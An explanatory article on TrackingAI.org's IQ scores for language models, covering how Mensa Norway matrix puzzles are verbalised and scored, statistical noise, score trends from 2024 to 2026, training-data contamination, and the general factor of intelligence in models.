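# IQ test scores of large language models tracked over time

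## How a language model is given an IQ score

TrackingAI.org gives intelligence tests to AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and reports the results as IQ scores. Its creator, Maxim Lott, is a journalist who has worked as executive producer of the video outlet Stossel TV and writes the newsletter Maximum Truth. He published his first IQ ranking of chatbots in March 2024. The site uses two tests. The public test consists of 35 picture puzzles that Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society Mensa, has put online. The offline test consists of puzzles that Lott keeps off the internet so that models cannot have read them in web text.

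Lott writes in *About TrackingAI* that he created the site so that anyone could see the current political opinions and biases of chatbots. He took the idea from David Rozado, who had made early snapshots of those biases. Lott paid for the site himself and hired a programmer to build it. At first, an IQ test was only a future plan, along with a maths test. But the site was already giving chatbots a political survey every day, and by early 2024 Lott had reasoned that he could track an intelligence test in the same way. He also used the ranking himself, to decide which chatbots were worth trying and to think about how capable AI was becoming and whether it might threaten human survival.

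### The IQ scale

An IQ score ranks a person against other people. A raw score, such as 22 questions right out of 35, doesn't show that rank by itself, so the test maker gives the test to a sample of people and uses their results to decide which IQ each raw score corresponds to. This is called norming. *Why a Norm Sample Matters for IQ Test Accuracy* (2026), an article from RIOT IQ, a company that sells such tests, stresses that the sample has to resemble the population in traits such as age, education and region, because the sample defines what "average" means.

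By convention the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. If a person's result lies z standard deviations above the average, then IQ = 100 + 15z. On the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, each IQ corresponds to a fixed share of the population:

| IQ | Standard deviations from average | Share of people who score lower | People at or above this score |
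|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −1 | 15.9% | 5 in 6 |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 130 | +2 | 97.7% | 1 in 44 |
| 136 | +2.4 | 99.2% | 1 in 122 |
| 145 | +3 | 99.87% | 1 in 741 |

Mensa admits the top 2 percent, which means an IQ of about 131 or higher. *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* (April 2025), an article on the cryptocurrency news site CryptoSlate, put o3's score above 98 percent of people. That is roughly the Mensa threshold, so it slightly understates a score of 136.

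The right-hand column also shows why high scores are unreliable. A norm sample of 1,000 people will contain about one person at 145 or above. RIOT IQ's *what does an iq of 155 mean* explains that with almost nobody that high in the sample, a small difference in raw score becomes a large difference in IQ.

Mensa Norway describes the score from its *IQ Test*, which ranges from 85 to 145, as "an indication of general cognitive abilities" and warns that it does not replace a professional test. Mensa International hosts the same test "for entertainment purposes only" and does not accept the result for membership. It credits Olav Hoel Dørum with writing the questions and devising the scoring. Mensa Norway's test page has no description of the people whose results were used to set the scale.

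### Turning a picture into words

Every question on the public test is a matrix puzzle, a grid of shapes with one cell missing. The test-taker works out the rule behind the grid and picks the missing shape from a list of options. Mensa Norway's example has nine cells and six options, lettered A to F. The test has 35 puzzles, which get harder and are worth one point each, and people have 25 minutes to complete them.

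Language models work most easily with text, so Lott rewrote the pictures as verbalised questions, that is, descriptions in words. An invented puzzle, not from either test, might come out like this:

> The puzzle is a grid of three rows and three columns. From left to right, the top row has a circle with one dot inside it, a square with two dots, and a triangle with three dots. The middle row has a square with two dots, a triangle with three dots, and a circle with four dots. The bottom row has a triangle with three dots, a circle with four dots, and an empty cell. Which option belongs in the empty cell? A: a square with four dots. B: a circle with five dots. C: a triangle with five dots. D: a square with five dots. E: a square with three dots. F: a circle with three dots.

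Two rules generate this grid. Each row has one circle, one square and one triangle, so the bottom row still needs a square. The number of dots increases by one with each step to the right, so the last cell needs five. The answer is D. Options A and E fit only the first rule, and B and C fit only the second, so someone who stops after finding one rule can choose a wrong answer.

In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), the post with his first scores, Lott's standard for these descriptions was that a "smart blind person" should in theory be able to draw the question accurately from them. A description can meet that standard by giving only what is in each cell, without stating the rule. Whoever writes it still does some of the solver's work. The picture is a pattern of dark marks on a white background, and someone who describes a cell as "a square with two dots" has already chosen to mention the shape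 and the count and to leave out, say, the dots' position. A person who takes the test on Mensa Norway's site has to make those choices alone.

### The procedure, from images to averages

Lott started with images. In early 2024 he gave several chatbots matrix tests as pictures, and all of them failed. ChatGPT-4 answered 39 of 196 questions correctly, which could easily have been luck, since random guessing would get about 34. But when Lott read its answers, he noticed that the model sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. He wanted to know how much of the failure was "bad thinking" and how much was "bad vision", so he described the 35 Mensa Norway puzzles in words. With the descriptions, ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers out of 35, enough for a score on Mensa Norway's scale.

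TrackingAI now runs both formats. Verbal entries get the text and vision versions get the question images, and Lott tracks the two separately even when the underlying model is the same. In April 2025, CryptoSlate reported that the text version of OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 122 on the public test and its vision version scored 86, a difference of more than two standard deviations that comes from the format. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a similar pattern in other research, in which a range of models did very well on verbal questions but struggled with visual and numerical ones.

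The prompt, the instruction that goes with each question, is harder to establish. In the 2024 trial, the model had to pick a letter. The only prompt Lott prints on his About page is for the political survey. It offers four choices, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and encourages two to five sentences of justification. CryptoSlate presented this as the method for the IQ tests, which cannot be right, since a matrix puzzle has six shapes to choose from and no statement to agree with. Lott wrote that prompt when he was still planning the IQ test.

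His rule for refusals has the same origin. If a model will not answer a question, TrackingAI asks it up to ten times, and if the model refuses every time, the site scores the most recent answer it gave earlier. Lott now repeats this rule in *Frequently Asked Questions*, on a page about the IQ results of vision versions, so it presumably applies to those results too, although his About page explains the reuse of old answers only for politics. Few models have any obvious reason to refuse a question about shapes, but if one refuses all ten times, its newest score is partly based on an older answer. Readers can look for such cases in the site's answer database, which lists the number of tries.

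A model's score also varies between attempts, because models usually generate text with some randomness, so in March 2024 Lott gave every model the test twice and averaged the results. By April 2025 the site was averaging each model's seven most recent runs, and CryptoSlate complained that it published no standard deviation or confidence interval with the average. The main chart now normally averages up to seven of the latest recorded runs on each test. A model recently added to the site may therefore have a score based on only one or two runs, while an older model's score is an average of seven.

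### From right answers to an IQ

Mensa Norway reports nothing below 85, the IQ that goes with 13 right answers. Several chatbots did worse than that in March 2024. Lott had noticed that near the bottom of the scale each question was worth 3 IQ points, so he carried the scale on downward at the same rate:

IQ = 85 − 3 × (13 − number right)

Under this formula, a test-taker that guesses at random has an expected IQ of about 63.5. With six options per question, it gets one in six of the 35 questions right, or about 5.8, which gives a score of 85 − 3 × (13 − 5.8). Lott called this the baseline that a model can expect just for understanding that it should name a letter. A person with this score would be in the bottom 1 percent of the population, while a model with this score has done no better than chance. A model with no right answers would still get an IQ of 46.

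Guessing also raises scores above the baseline, for both people and models, because Mensa Norway doesn't deduct points for wrong answers and tells people to guess when unsure. Someone who solves k puzzles and guesses the rest can expect k + (35 − k)/6 right answers. Getting 13 right therefore corresponds to solving between eight and nine puzzles, and getting 25 right corresponds to solving 23.

ChatGPT-4's score of 13 was very unlikely to be luck. Over two runs, it answered 26 of 70 questions correctly. Someone guessing at random would average 11.7 correct answers with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the model scored more than four standard deviations above that average. To check this, Lott simulated a million random guessers and published the share of them that each model beat.

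The same rate of three points per right answer appears to hold at the top of the scale. Thirteen right answers score 85, so 35 would score 85 + 3 × 22 = 151, which Lott now gives as the highest score the public test can report. The formula reaches Mensa Norway's own maximum of 145 at 33 right answers. Scores above 145, such as the 150 in CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* (2026), and scores below 85 come from Lott's scale, not Mensa Norway's.

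### How much of a score is noise

With only 35 questions at 3 points each, luck matters a good deal. Take a model that gets 25 right, as OpenAI's o1 did in September 2024 according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. By the formula its IQ is 121. The simplest model of chance, the binomial, treats each question as a separate draw with the same probability of success, here 25/35 or 0.71. The standard deviation of the number right is then

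√(35 × 0.71 × 0.29) ≈ 2.7 questions, or 8 IQ points.

So a single run at 121 is compatible with anything from about 105 to 137, allowing two standard deviations either way. Human scores also have an error, but it is smaller on good tests. RIOT IQ quotes the US Supreme Court's advice to read a score as a range, for example five points on either side.

Averaging several runs reduces only the part of the 8 points that comes from variation between runs. If that were all of it, averaging two runs would cut the 8 points to 5.7, and averaging seven would cut them to 3. But a model solves some puzzles every time and fails others every time, so its scores vary less between runs. Suppose it always solves 20 of the 35 questions, always fails 5, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 10. It still averages 25, but its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of only 1.6 questions,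 or just under 5 IQ points, and averaging seven runs brings that below 2.

Averaging repeated runs does not remove the error that comes from which puzzles happen to be on the test. Another 35 similar puzzles might include more that the model always fails, and repeating the original 35 would never reveal this. In the example above, if the puzzles are a random draw from a large pool, the total error falls from 8 points with one run to 6.7 with seven, and more runs would never bring it below 6.5. The real error is probably somewhat lower, because Mensa Norway did not draw its puzzles at random but arranged them from easy to hard. Even so, a seven-run average that barely changes from week to week may look much more precise than it is.

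Comparisons between models on the same test are more reliable, since every model is given the same 35 puzzles, but a gap of 3 points is still only one question. Charts of the highest score over time have a further upward bias. If ten equally able models each have a run-to-run error of 3 points after averaging, the highest of their scores will average 4 to 5 points above their true level.

### The offline test

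Lott does not publish the text, images or answers of the offline questions, because models could then learn them. On his About and FAQ pages he gives the test's ceiling, which is 136, but leaves out other details that he could disclose without giving any puzzle away. He does not name the test's author, give its length, explain how right answers are converted into an IQ, or mention any sample of people whose results were used to set the scale.

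News reports fill some of the gaps, but not very reliably. The Deep Dive credited Lott himself with creating the new questions. CryptoSlate reported that there were 100 pattern-recognition questions, but the same article mistook the political prompt for the IQ prompt, so the number may be wrong. If it is right, the offline test cannot use the public test's rule of 3 IQ points per question, because its scores would span 300 points. Its scores would also be less noisy. A model that solves 71 percent of the puzzles on average has a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points in one run of 35 questions and 4.5 in one run of 100. Without knowing the offline test's length and conversion rule, people outside the project cannot calculate the error of its scores as they can for the public test.

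The more serious gap is that Lott has not explained on the site how offline results are converted to IQ scores. A score of 100 ought to mean that a model did as well as the average person on those puzzles. That could rest on a real sample of people, a comparison with the difficulty of other tests, or the test author's own judgement, which are very different grounds for the same number. Even a real sample, if small, would not settle the upper end of the scale, because on average fewer than one in 100 ordinary people would reach 136. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) nevertheless charts the offline scores against the human bell curve, though it lists the opacity of private tests among the uncertainties. The missing explanation does not affect the order of the models, since a model that solves more of the puzzles should get a higher score under any sensible conversion, but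 their distance from the average person depends entirely on the conversion used.

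## The scores from 2024 to 2026

Between March 2024 and April 2026, the highest score on TrackingAI's public test rose from 101 to 150, one point below the maximum of 151. On the offline test, the highest score rose from 116 in April 2025 to the maximum of 136 in July 2026.

TrackingAI averages each model's latest runs, so a model's score can change from week to week. The table lists top or near-top scores among models that worked from verbal descriptions. A dash means the reports give no figure.

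| Date | Model and developer | Public test | Offline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 (Anthropic) | 101 | – |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | about 120 | perhaps 100 |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 136 | 116 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 142 | about 130 |
| November 2025 | Grok-4 (xAI) | – | 126 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 147 | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) | 141 | 127 |
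| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 141 | 127 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 150 | – |
| April 2026 | Grok-4.20 Expert Mode (xAI) | 145 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra (OpenAI) | – | 136 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | – | 130 |

The early public scores come from Lott's trials. Anthropic released Claude 3 when he was halfway through writing *AIs ranked by IQ*, and it immediately ranked first. Lott's formula gives 121 for o1 in September 2024, though the newsletter What's brewing in AI reported 120. CryptoSlate reported both of o3's scores in April 2025, and Analytics Vidhya's December 2025 ranking, *IQ of AI*, lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147.

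The early offline scores are less clear. Lott introduced the offline questions in September 2024 to check o1's result. According to What's brewing in AI, every model did worse on them than on the public test, but o1 kept a large lead. The Deep Dive concluded from the two tests that the IQ of AI was between 100 and 120, which suggests that o1 scored about 100 offline. In March 2026, Sergey Diakov reported on the website Aigazine that the best model of two years earlier had scored 92 offline. Lott had no offline test in early 2024, so he presumably tested that model later and dated the score by the model's release.

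IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) does not name the test on which Grok-4 scored 126, but it was very probably the offline one. The article describes Gemini 3 Pro as only marginally ahead, and Gemini scored about 130 on the offline test and 142 on the public one.

Reports from April 2026 give different scores for GPT-5.4 Pro. CryptoSlate gave its public score as 150. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) gave the vision version 145, tied with Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, so both numbers can be right. But Pulse called 145 the highest score of any model, so either it left out the text version or the text version's average had dropped since CryptoSlate's article.

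### The first model to pass 130 offline

GPT-5.6 was the first model to score above 130 on the offline test, according to two articles from 16 July 2026: ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from Taiwan, and 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), from China. Two earlier reports seem to contradict this. Saad Ullah, also on Aigazine, wrote that Gemini 3 Pro scored about 130 offline. Diakov wrote that an unnamed AI had reached Mensa level offline for the first time and was outperforming 98 percent of people.

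Gemini averaged 130 in November 2025, but Parsers VC's *Next-Gen AI* (2025) had it at 127 by 19 December. The model was new in November, so the earlier average may have covered only a run or two. Diakov's 98 percent fits any score from 130 to 132. If his model scored exactly 130, it equalled Claude Fable 5's score in July but did not pass 130. GPT-5.6 is therefore the first model known to have passed 130, but probably not the first to reach it, and another model may have scored 131 or 132 a few months earlier.

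### Points per month

The rate of increase depends heavily on which scores one compares:

| Test | From | To | Rise | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | March 2024 (101) | September 2024 (120) | 19 | 3.2 |
| Public | September 2024 (120) | April 2025 (136) | 16 | 2.3 |
| Public | April 2025 (136) | December 2025 (147) | 11 | 1.4 |
| Public | December 2025 (147) | April 2026 (150) | 3 | 0.8 |
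| Public | March 2024 (101) | April 2026 (150) | 49 | 2.0 |
| Offline | April 2025 (116) | November 2025 (130) | 14 | 2.0 |
| Offline | April 2025 (116) | December 2025 (127) | 11 | 1.4 |
| Offline | December 2025 (127) | July 2026 (136) | 9 | 1.3 |
| Offline | April 2025 (116) | July 2026 (136) | 20 | 1.3 |

From April to December 2025, the best reported score rose by 11 points on each test. Over the whole record, scores rose faster on the public test, by 2.0 points a month compared with 1.3 on the other test, but the public test's record starts a year earlier, when its scores were rising fastest.

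Even that match depends on which models are included. Parsers VC's account of the December ranking puts GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro at the top and gives no score for GPT-5.2 Pro. If GPT-5.2 Pro is left out of the public series too, the December figure is 141 instead of 147, and the public test score rose by only 5 points in those eight months, or 0.6 a month.

The monthly rate also depends on where the public series starts. If Lott had finished his post a few days earlier, before Claude 3 came out, the natural starting point would have been ChatGPT-4's 85, and the rise to April 2026 would be 65 points, or 2.6 a month. If the offline series starts from Diakov's 92, dated to March 2024, it rises 1.6 points a month up to July 2026.

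### What the ceilings do to the trend

On the public test, scores rose more slowly in each period in the table than in the one before. The test's ceiling would produce this pattern even if AI progress were steady, so the pattern alone isn't evidence of a slowdown. With its score of 136, o3 already had 30 of the 35 answers right, so no later model could beat it by more than 15 points. At the pace of mid-2024, models would have gained those 15 points in five months.

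By contrast, progress seems to have sped up when measured by the number of mistakes. Lott's formula converts the scores back to about 17 wrong answers for Claude 3, 10 for o1 and 5 for o3. GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 1.3 mistakes per run and GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 0.3. Mistakes halved in the seven months to April 2025, fell by almost three quarters in the next eight months, and fell by another three quarters in the four months after that. But the last drop was only one puzzle per run, which is too little to establish a trend.

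On Lott's extended scale, a model averages 150 if it makes one mistake in three runs, or two or three mistakes in seven. If TrackingAI applied Mensa Norway's limit to each run, no average could exceed 145. CryptoSlate's statement that GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher than 99.96 percent of people is based on applying the bell curve to scores above 145, which Mensa Norway does not give to people.

On the offline test, ETtoday reported exactly 136, the highest possible score, for GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and the vision version. Because the scores are averages, these versions must have had full marks on practically every run. Their true levels may differ, but this test cannot measure the difference. The rise of 1.3 points a month since April 2025 is a minimum, since GPT-5.6 might have scored higher on a test with a higher ceiling. GPT-5.6 Luna Max scored between 117 and 123, not far above o3's score 15 months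 earlier.

These results predate GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. However capable those models are, they can beat the earlier records by at most one point on the public test and cannot beat them on the offline test.

### How the forecasts fared

In September 2024, after o1's result, Lott predicted, "We should start seeing AIs breaking 140 IQ in 2026." This was more cautious than extrapolating the recent trend. The best public score had just risen by about 20 points in six months, and at that pace it would have passed 140 by the spring of 2025.

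His forecast was slightly too cautious for the public test, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 142 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147 in December, shortly before the year he named. No model can reach 140 on the offline test because its scale stops at 136, so that test can't be used to check the forecast. If the scale had continued and scores had kept rising at 1.3 points a month from GPT-5.6's 136, they would have reached 140 in about October 2026.

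Lott had made a looser extrapolation in March 2024 in *AIs ranked by IQ*, where he took the steady rise from one Claude generation to the next as a sign of rapid progress and considered what would follow if growth continued at that rate. Scores did continue to rise, as shown in Voronoi's chart *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (5 June 2025), where Claude 4 Sonnet scored 127 on the public test, 26 points above Claude 3. But in TrackingAI figures published about a week later, the same model scored 118, which reduces the gain to 17 points. Anthropic had released the model only in May, so its average probably still came from few runs.

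Ten people on the prediction site Metaculus forecast an answer to a question closer to the offline test, *When will the first AI model exceed 130 IQ* (2025). The question opened in March 2025 and covered tests outside a model's training data. Their estimate was 2 April 2026, which was about three and a half months too early if GPT-5.6 was the first, but right almost to the month if Diakov's unnamed model scored 131 or 132.

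### From descriptions to pictures

Vision versions improved faster than models that work from descriptions of the puzzles. In June 2025, some vision versions still appeared to be guessing. In Voronoi's chart, GPT-4o's vision version scored 63 and Grok-3 Think's scored 60 on the public test, where random answers earn about 63.5. Stronger models also scored much lower on images than on descriptions. In mid-June, o3 scored 133 on the descriptions and 86 on the images, or about 29 right answers against 13. Claude 4 Opus scored 118 on the descriptions and 80 on the images.

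The best vision score on the public test at that point was Claude 4 Sonnet's 97. Six months later Analytics Vidhya listed the vision version of GPT-5.2 Pro at 135, a rise of more than 6 points a month, about twice the fastest rate in the table above. The gap between OpenAI's best text and vision scores shrank from 47 points in June to 12 in December, and to 5 in April 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 on descriptions and 145 on images.

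In July 2026 the gap was zero, with both versions of GPT-5.6 scoring 136 on the offline test. Because 136 is the highest score the test can give, the tie does not prove that the model handles pictures as well as words, and harder puzzles might still separate the two versions. It does show that the model no longer needs written descriptions to score this high, so the descriptions can no longer explain the high scores of the strongest models.

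Weaker models may not have caught up in the same way, since the gaps Petrova described in June 2026 came from a range of commercial and open-source models.

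## Whether the models had met the questions before

A model can score higher on a puzzle test without reasoning any better. Its training data may be contaminated, meaning that it contains the exact questions with their answers, or discussions of them, such as a forum post explaining the rule behind a hard puzzle. The model may also benefit from a practice effect if it has trained on many other matrix puzzles and recognises the usual rules in puzzles it has never seen.

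The public test is open to all of this because its pictures are on the web. Models that worked from descriptions had some protection in March 2024, because Lott had just written the descriptions, so no model could have read the questions in that form. A leaked answer key with the entry "question 12: D" would have helped only a model that could recognise question 12 from his wording. That protection has since weakened, because later models could have read Lott's detailed examples in *AIs ranked by IQ* during training, as well as the puzzle of the day that TrackingAI has displayed with the models' answers and reasoning.

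As long as the offline questions stay off the web, models cannot have read them, their answers or discussions of them there. But keeping the questions private doesn't prevent models from learning from similar puzzles. Matrix puzzles use a fairly small set of rules, such as rotating a shape or adding a dot at each step, so a puzzle with new shapes may still follow a familiar rule. CryptoSlate reported that TrackingAI accepts that indirect exposure and familiarity with the format remain possible.

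Another benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, shows why practice is hard to separate from ability. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how one grid in each pair becomes the other. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a statement by François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, that o3 had trained on the benchmark's public training set and then scored 75.7 percent on a "semi-private" set of tasks. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent. The organisers publish the training set for models to train on, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. But Chollet's statement doesn't include a score for o3 without that training, so readers can't tell from it how much of the 70-point difference came from practice.

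### What o1's lead showed

Lott's first argument against memorisation was that o1 kept its large lead over other models on the offline questions. The Deep Dive took this as a sign of better reasoning rather than memorised answers.

The result does support the narrower claim that answers only o1 had memorised cannot explain its lead. If they did, o1 would have fallen back towards the other models offline, and it didn't. But if every model had memorised about the same number of public answers, all of them would have dropped by a similar amount offline and kept their order. What's brewing in AI's *o1 has an IQ of ≈120* (2024) reported much the same pattern, with fairly consistent differences between the models. A lead that came from practice would also have survived the switch to offline questions.

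### Why the gap does not measure contamination

In April 2025, o3 scored 20 points higher on the public test than on the offline test. It is tempting to treat the 20 points as the value of having seen the questions. CryptoSlate suggested familiarity as one explanation, and a better fit with the public test's structure as another. But the offline test may simply be harder, or its scale may give a lower IQ for an equally good performance. Leaving practice aside, the gap has three parts:

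gap = difference between the two scales + effect of contamination + noise

The scores alone don't show how much of o3's 20-point gap between the two tests comes from their scales. To find out, Lott would need a group of people who had seen neither test to take both. If they averaged 15 points higher on the public test, the scales would account for 15 of the 20 points. If they averaged the same on both, the gap would need another explanation. TrackingAI has no such comparison on its site.

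The other scores that CryptoSlate reported that month make the simple reading harder to sustain:

| Model | Public test | Offline test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| o1 Pro, vision version | 86 | 97 | −11 |

The vision version of o1 Pro scored higher on the questions it could not have seen. Memorised answers would have had the opposite effect, so something else must explain the gap, perhaps noise or offline pictures that are easier to read.

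Comparing the gaps of different models would cancel out the difference between the scales only if that difference is the same at every score, which it may not be. GPT-4o's gap is 22 points wider than Llama 4 Maverick's, but its offline score of 64 is about what random guessing earns on the public test. If the offline scale has a similar floor, GPT-4o was close to guessing, and its gap is weak evidence about whether it had met the questions before.

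Jaš relies on the trend instead and finds two possible signs of contamination. One is that older models still rank fairly high on the public test, while very recent models hold most of the top scores on the offline test. The public test's ceiling could produce the same pattern, since it limits how far strong models can score above one another. Contamination should also help newer models more, because the web has accumulated more material about the questions.

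The other sign is that scores rose faster on the public test than on the offline one between May 2024 and September 2025, from about 80 to 140 compared with about 70 to 125. The difference between the two rises is only 5 points, or less than two questions on the public test. The public starting point of 80 is also doubtful, because Claude 3 had already scored 101 in March 2024. Measured from 101, the public rise would be 39 points, which is smaller than the offline rise of 55.

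A smaller gap in 2026 would not show that contamination had fallen either, because the gap can shrink simply because offline scores rise. A model that had memorised every public answer would always score the maximum of 151 on the public test. If it scored 116 offline, its gap would be 35 points. If later versions scored 127 and then 136 offline, the gap would shrink to 24 and then 15, even though they had also memorised the whole public test. GPT-5.6 scored 136 offline, so its gap cannot be more than 15 points. Lott gives 136 as the offline test's maximum score, so a model that solved every puzzle on both tests without having seen either would also have a gap of 15.

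### What the offline rise shows

The best offline score rose 20 points between April 2025 and July 2026. This rise is better evidence than the gap between public and offline scores because it comes from a single test, so a difference in difficulty between the two tests cannot explain it, provided that Lott has kept the same questions and conversion. The best reported scores on the two tests also rose equally between April and December 2025. If memorised web text had been driving the trend, public scores should have climbed while offline scores stayed roughly level.

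So memorisation of web text does not explain all of the upward trend. It may still have inflated some public scores by several points, and practice could have contributed to the rise on both tests.

### How private the offline questions are

Lott's offline questions aren't on the web, but to test a commercial model, TrackingAI has to send them to the company that runs it. OpenAI received them for at least five models before GPT-5.6: GPT-4o, o1, o1 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. At seven runs per model, that is 35 copies of every question in under two years, not counting vision versions. ETtoday says the private set is meant to reduce the chance of earlier exposure, which is more accurate than calling the questions unseen.

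Whether a company may train on these prompts depends on how TrackingAI sends them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did not by default train on what customers sent through their APIs, which let other software use their models. They could train on conversations in their consumer apps unless the user had opted out. Google could use prompts from the free tier of its Gemini API to improve its products, but not prompts from paid use. TrackingAI may use more than one of these routes. For example, one of its entries is Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, and Expert Mode is a setting in Grok's chat app.

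Even if a company trained on the prompts, the harm would probably be limited, because TrackingAI sends the questions without the answers. A model would become familiar with the puzzles and perhaps with an earlier model's attempts, some of them wrong. Reliable answers would have to come from someone at the company who solved the puzzles, or from a stronger model. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but outsiders cannot check.

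ARC's organisers call this "semi-private". They send one set of tasks to commercial models and keep another for competition entries that run without internet access. Lott could get similar protection for models that anyone can download, such as Llama 4 Maverick, by running them on his own computer.

### Testing for memorisation directly

A more direct check is to change a question so that it requires the same reasoning but a memorised answer no longer helps. This could be done with the invented puzzle with shapes and dots, whose right answer was "D: a square with five dots".

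- **Reordering the options.** If the square with five dots moves to B, a model that has memorised the letter D will now get the question wrong.
- **Rewording the puzzle.** Stars, crosses and stripes can replace the shapes and dots. This also catches a model that has memorised "a square with five dots" and not just the letter.
- **Replacing the right option.** The square with five dots disappears and "none of the other answers" takes its place, so the model has to reject every remaining option.
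- **Generating new puzzles.** A program picks rules at random, draws a grid and works out the answer. Nobody can have seen the result, although a model may have practised the rules.

The reordering test would be quick and sensitive. If o3's entire 20-point gap came from memorised answer letters, it would lose six or seven of its 30 right answers on the public test once the letters changed. That is a far larger drop than chance should produce in its average over seven runs.

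Salido and colleagues, in *None of the Others* (2025), tried the replacement method on exam questions in English and Spanish. Scores fell by an average of 57 percent on MMLU, a widely used public benchmark, and by 50 percent on a private set of university entrance questions. The larger fall on the public questions is a sign of contamination, but scores fell nearly as much on the private ones, so much of the fall must have another cause. Rejecting every option is probably harder than recognising a correct one, even for a model that has memorised nothing.

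A human comparison group helps with that problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, compared people and GPT models on matrices made of digits. When the researchers moved the empty cell away from its usual corner, the models did much worse and people did not, which suggests that the models depended on the familiar layout. Replacing the digits with symbols had no such effect. The study tested no model later than GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

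Giacomo Camposampiero and colleagues tested reasoning models on generated matrix puzzles in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025). The models received the puzzles as text, as in Lott's verbalised questions. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 86.6 percent of the standard puzzles but only 17 percent of a harder set, where guessing would earn 12.5 percent. DeepSeek R1's score fell from 80.6 to 23.2 percent. The harder puzzles had longer rows, a wider range of values, uncertain readings of those values and irrelevant random details. The results suggest that Lott's descriptions may have made the task easier for models of that period, because whoever describes a picture in words leaves out details that seem irrelevant. They do not prove memorisation, because the harder puzzles differed in so many ways and there was no human group for comparison.

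Newer models also give inconsistent answers, which need not be due to memorisation. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which repeats simple everyday questions and varies them slightly. According to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), the best models solved almost every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 answered every repeat and variant correctly. A fair memorisation check therefore has to compare the drop in scores on changed questions with the ordinary variation in scores on the originals. TrackingAI runs each test repeatedly, so it already has the data on ordinary variation.

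Nobody appears to have published a check of this kind on TrackingAI's questions. Jaš infers possible contamination from the scores alone, and the news reports describe no reworded or reordered version of either test. Outside researchers could run such a check on the public test because its pictures are online, but only Lott can run one on the offline test.

He could also check whether the offline questions have leaked by writing a second private set and giving both sets to GPT-5.6 and to an older model that he can run on his own computer. The older model's scores would show whether the new set is harder. If the older model did equally well on both sets but GPT-5.6 did clearly worse on the new one, the most likely explanation would be that GPT-5.6 had been exposed to the old questions.

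## What an IQ score says about a machine

If GPT-5.6 had never encountered any of the offline questions, its score of 136 would accurately measure how well it solves matrix puzzles, but few people need matrix puzzles solved. A person's IQ score is interesting because it helps predict their other abilities, and a model's score may or may not do the same.

### Why the score is informative about people

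In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He attributed this to a general factor, g. Ilić and Gignac (2024) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that two such tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and that g accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in people's scores.

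If two tests both use the IQ scale and correlate at r, the best guess for a person's second score is

expected second score = 100 + r × (first score − 100)

With a correlation of 0.5, someone who scores 136 on matrix puzzles should score about 118 on a vocabulary test, give or take 13 points. One kind of puzzle is therefore only a loose guide to any other ability. Clinical tests do better by combining many kinds of task. The most widely used is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, or WAIS.

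The general factor is also linked to job performance, education and health, according to research cited in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). An employer can use that link to predict job performance without knowing what causes it. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the idea that a single mental capacity produces it, which psychologists still dispute. Because the cause is unsettled, researchers can't assume that a pattern found in people also holds for language models, and have to test the models for it.

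### A general factor in models

Ilić and Gignac analysed results from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered maths, factual knowledge, reading and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a stronger factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

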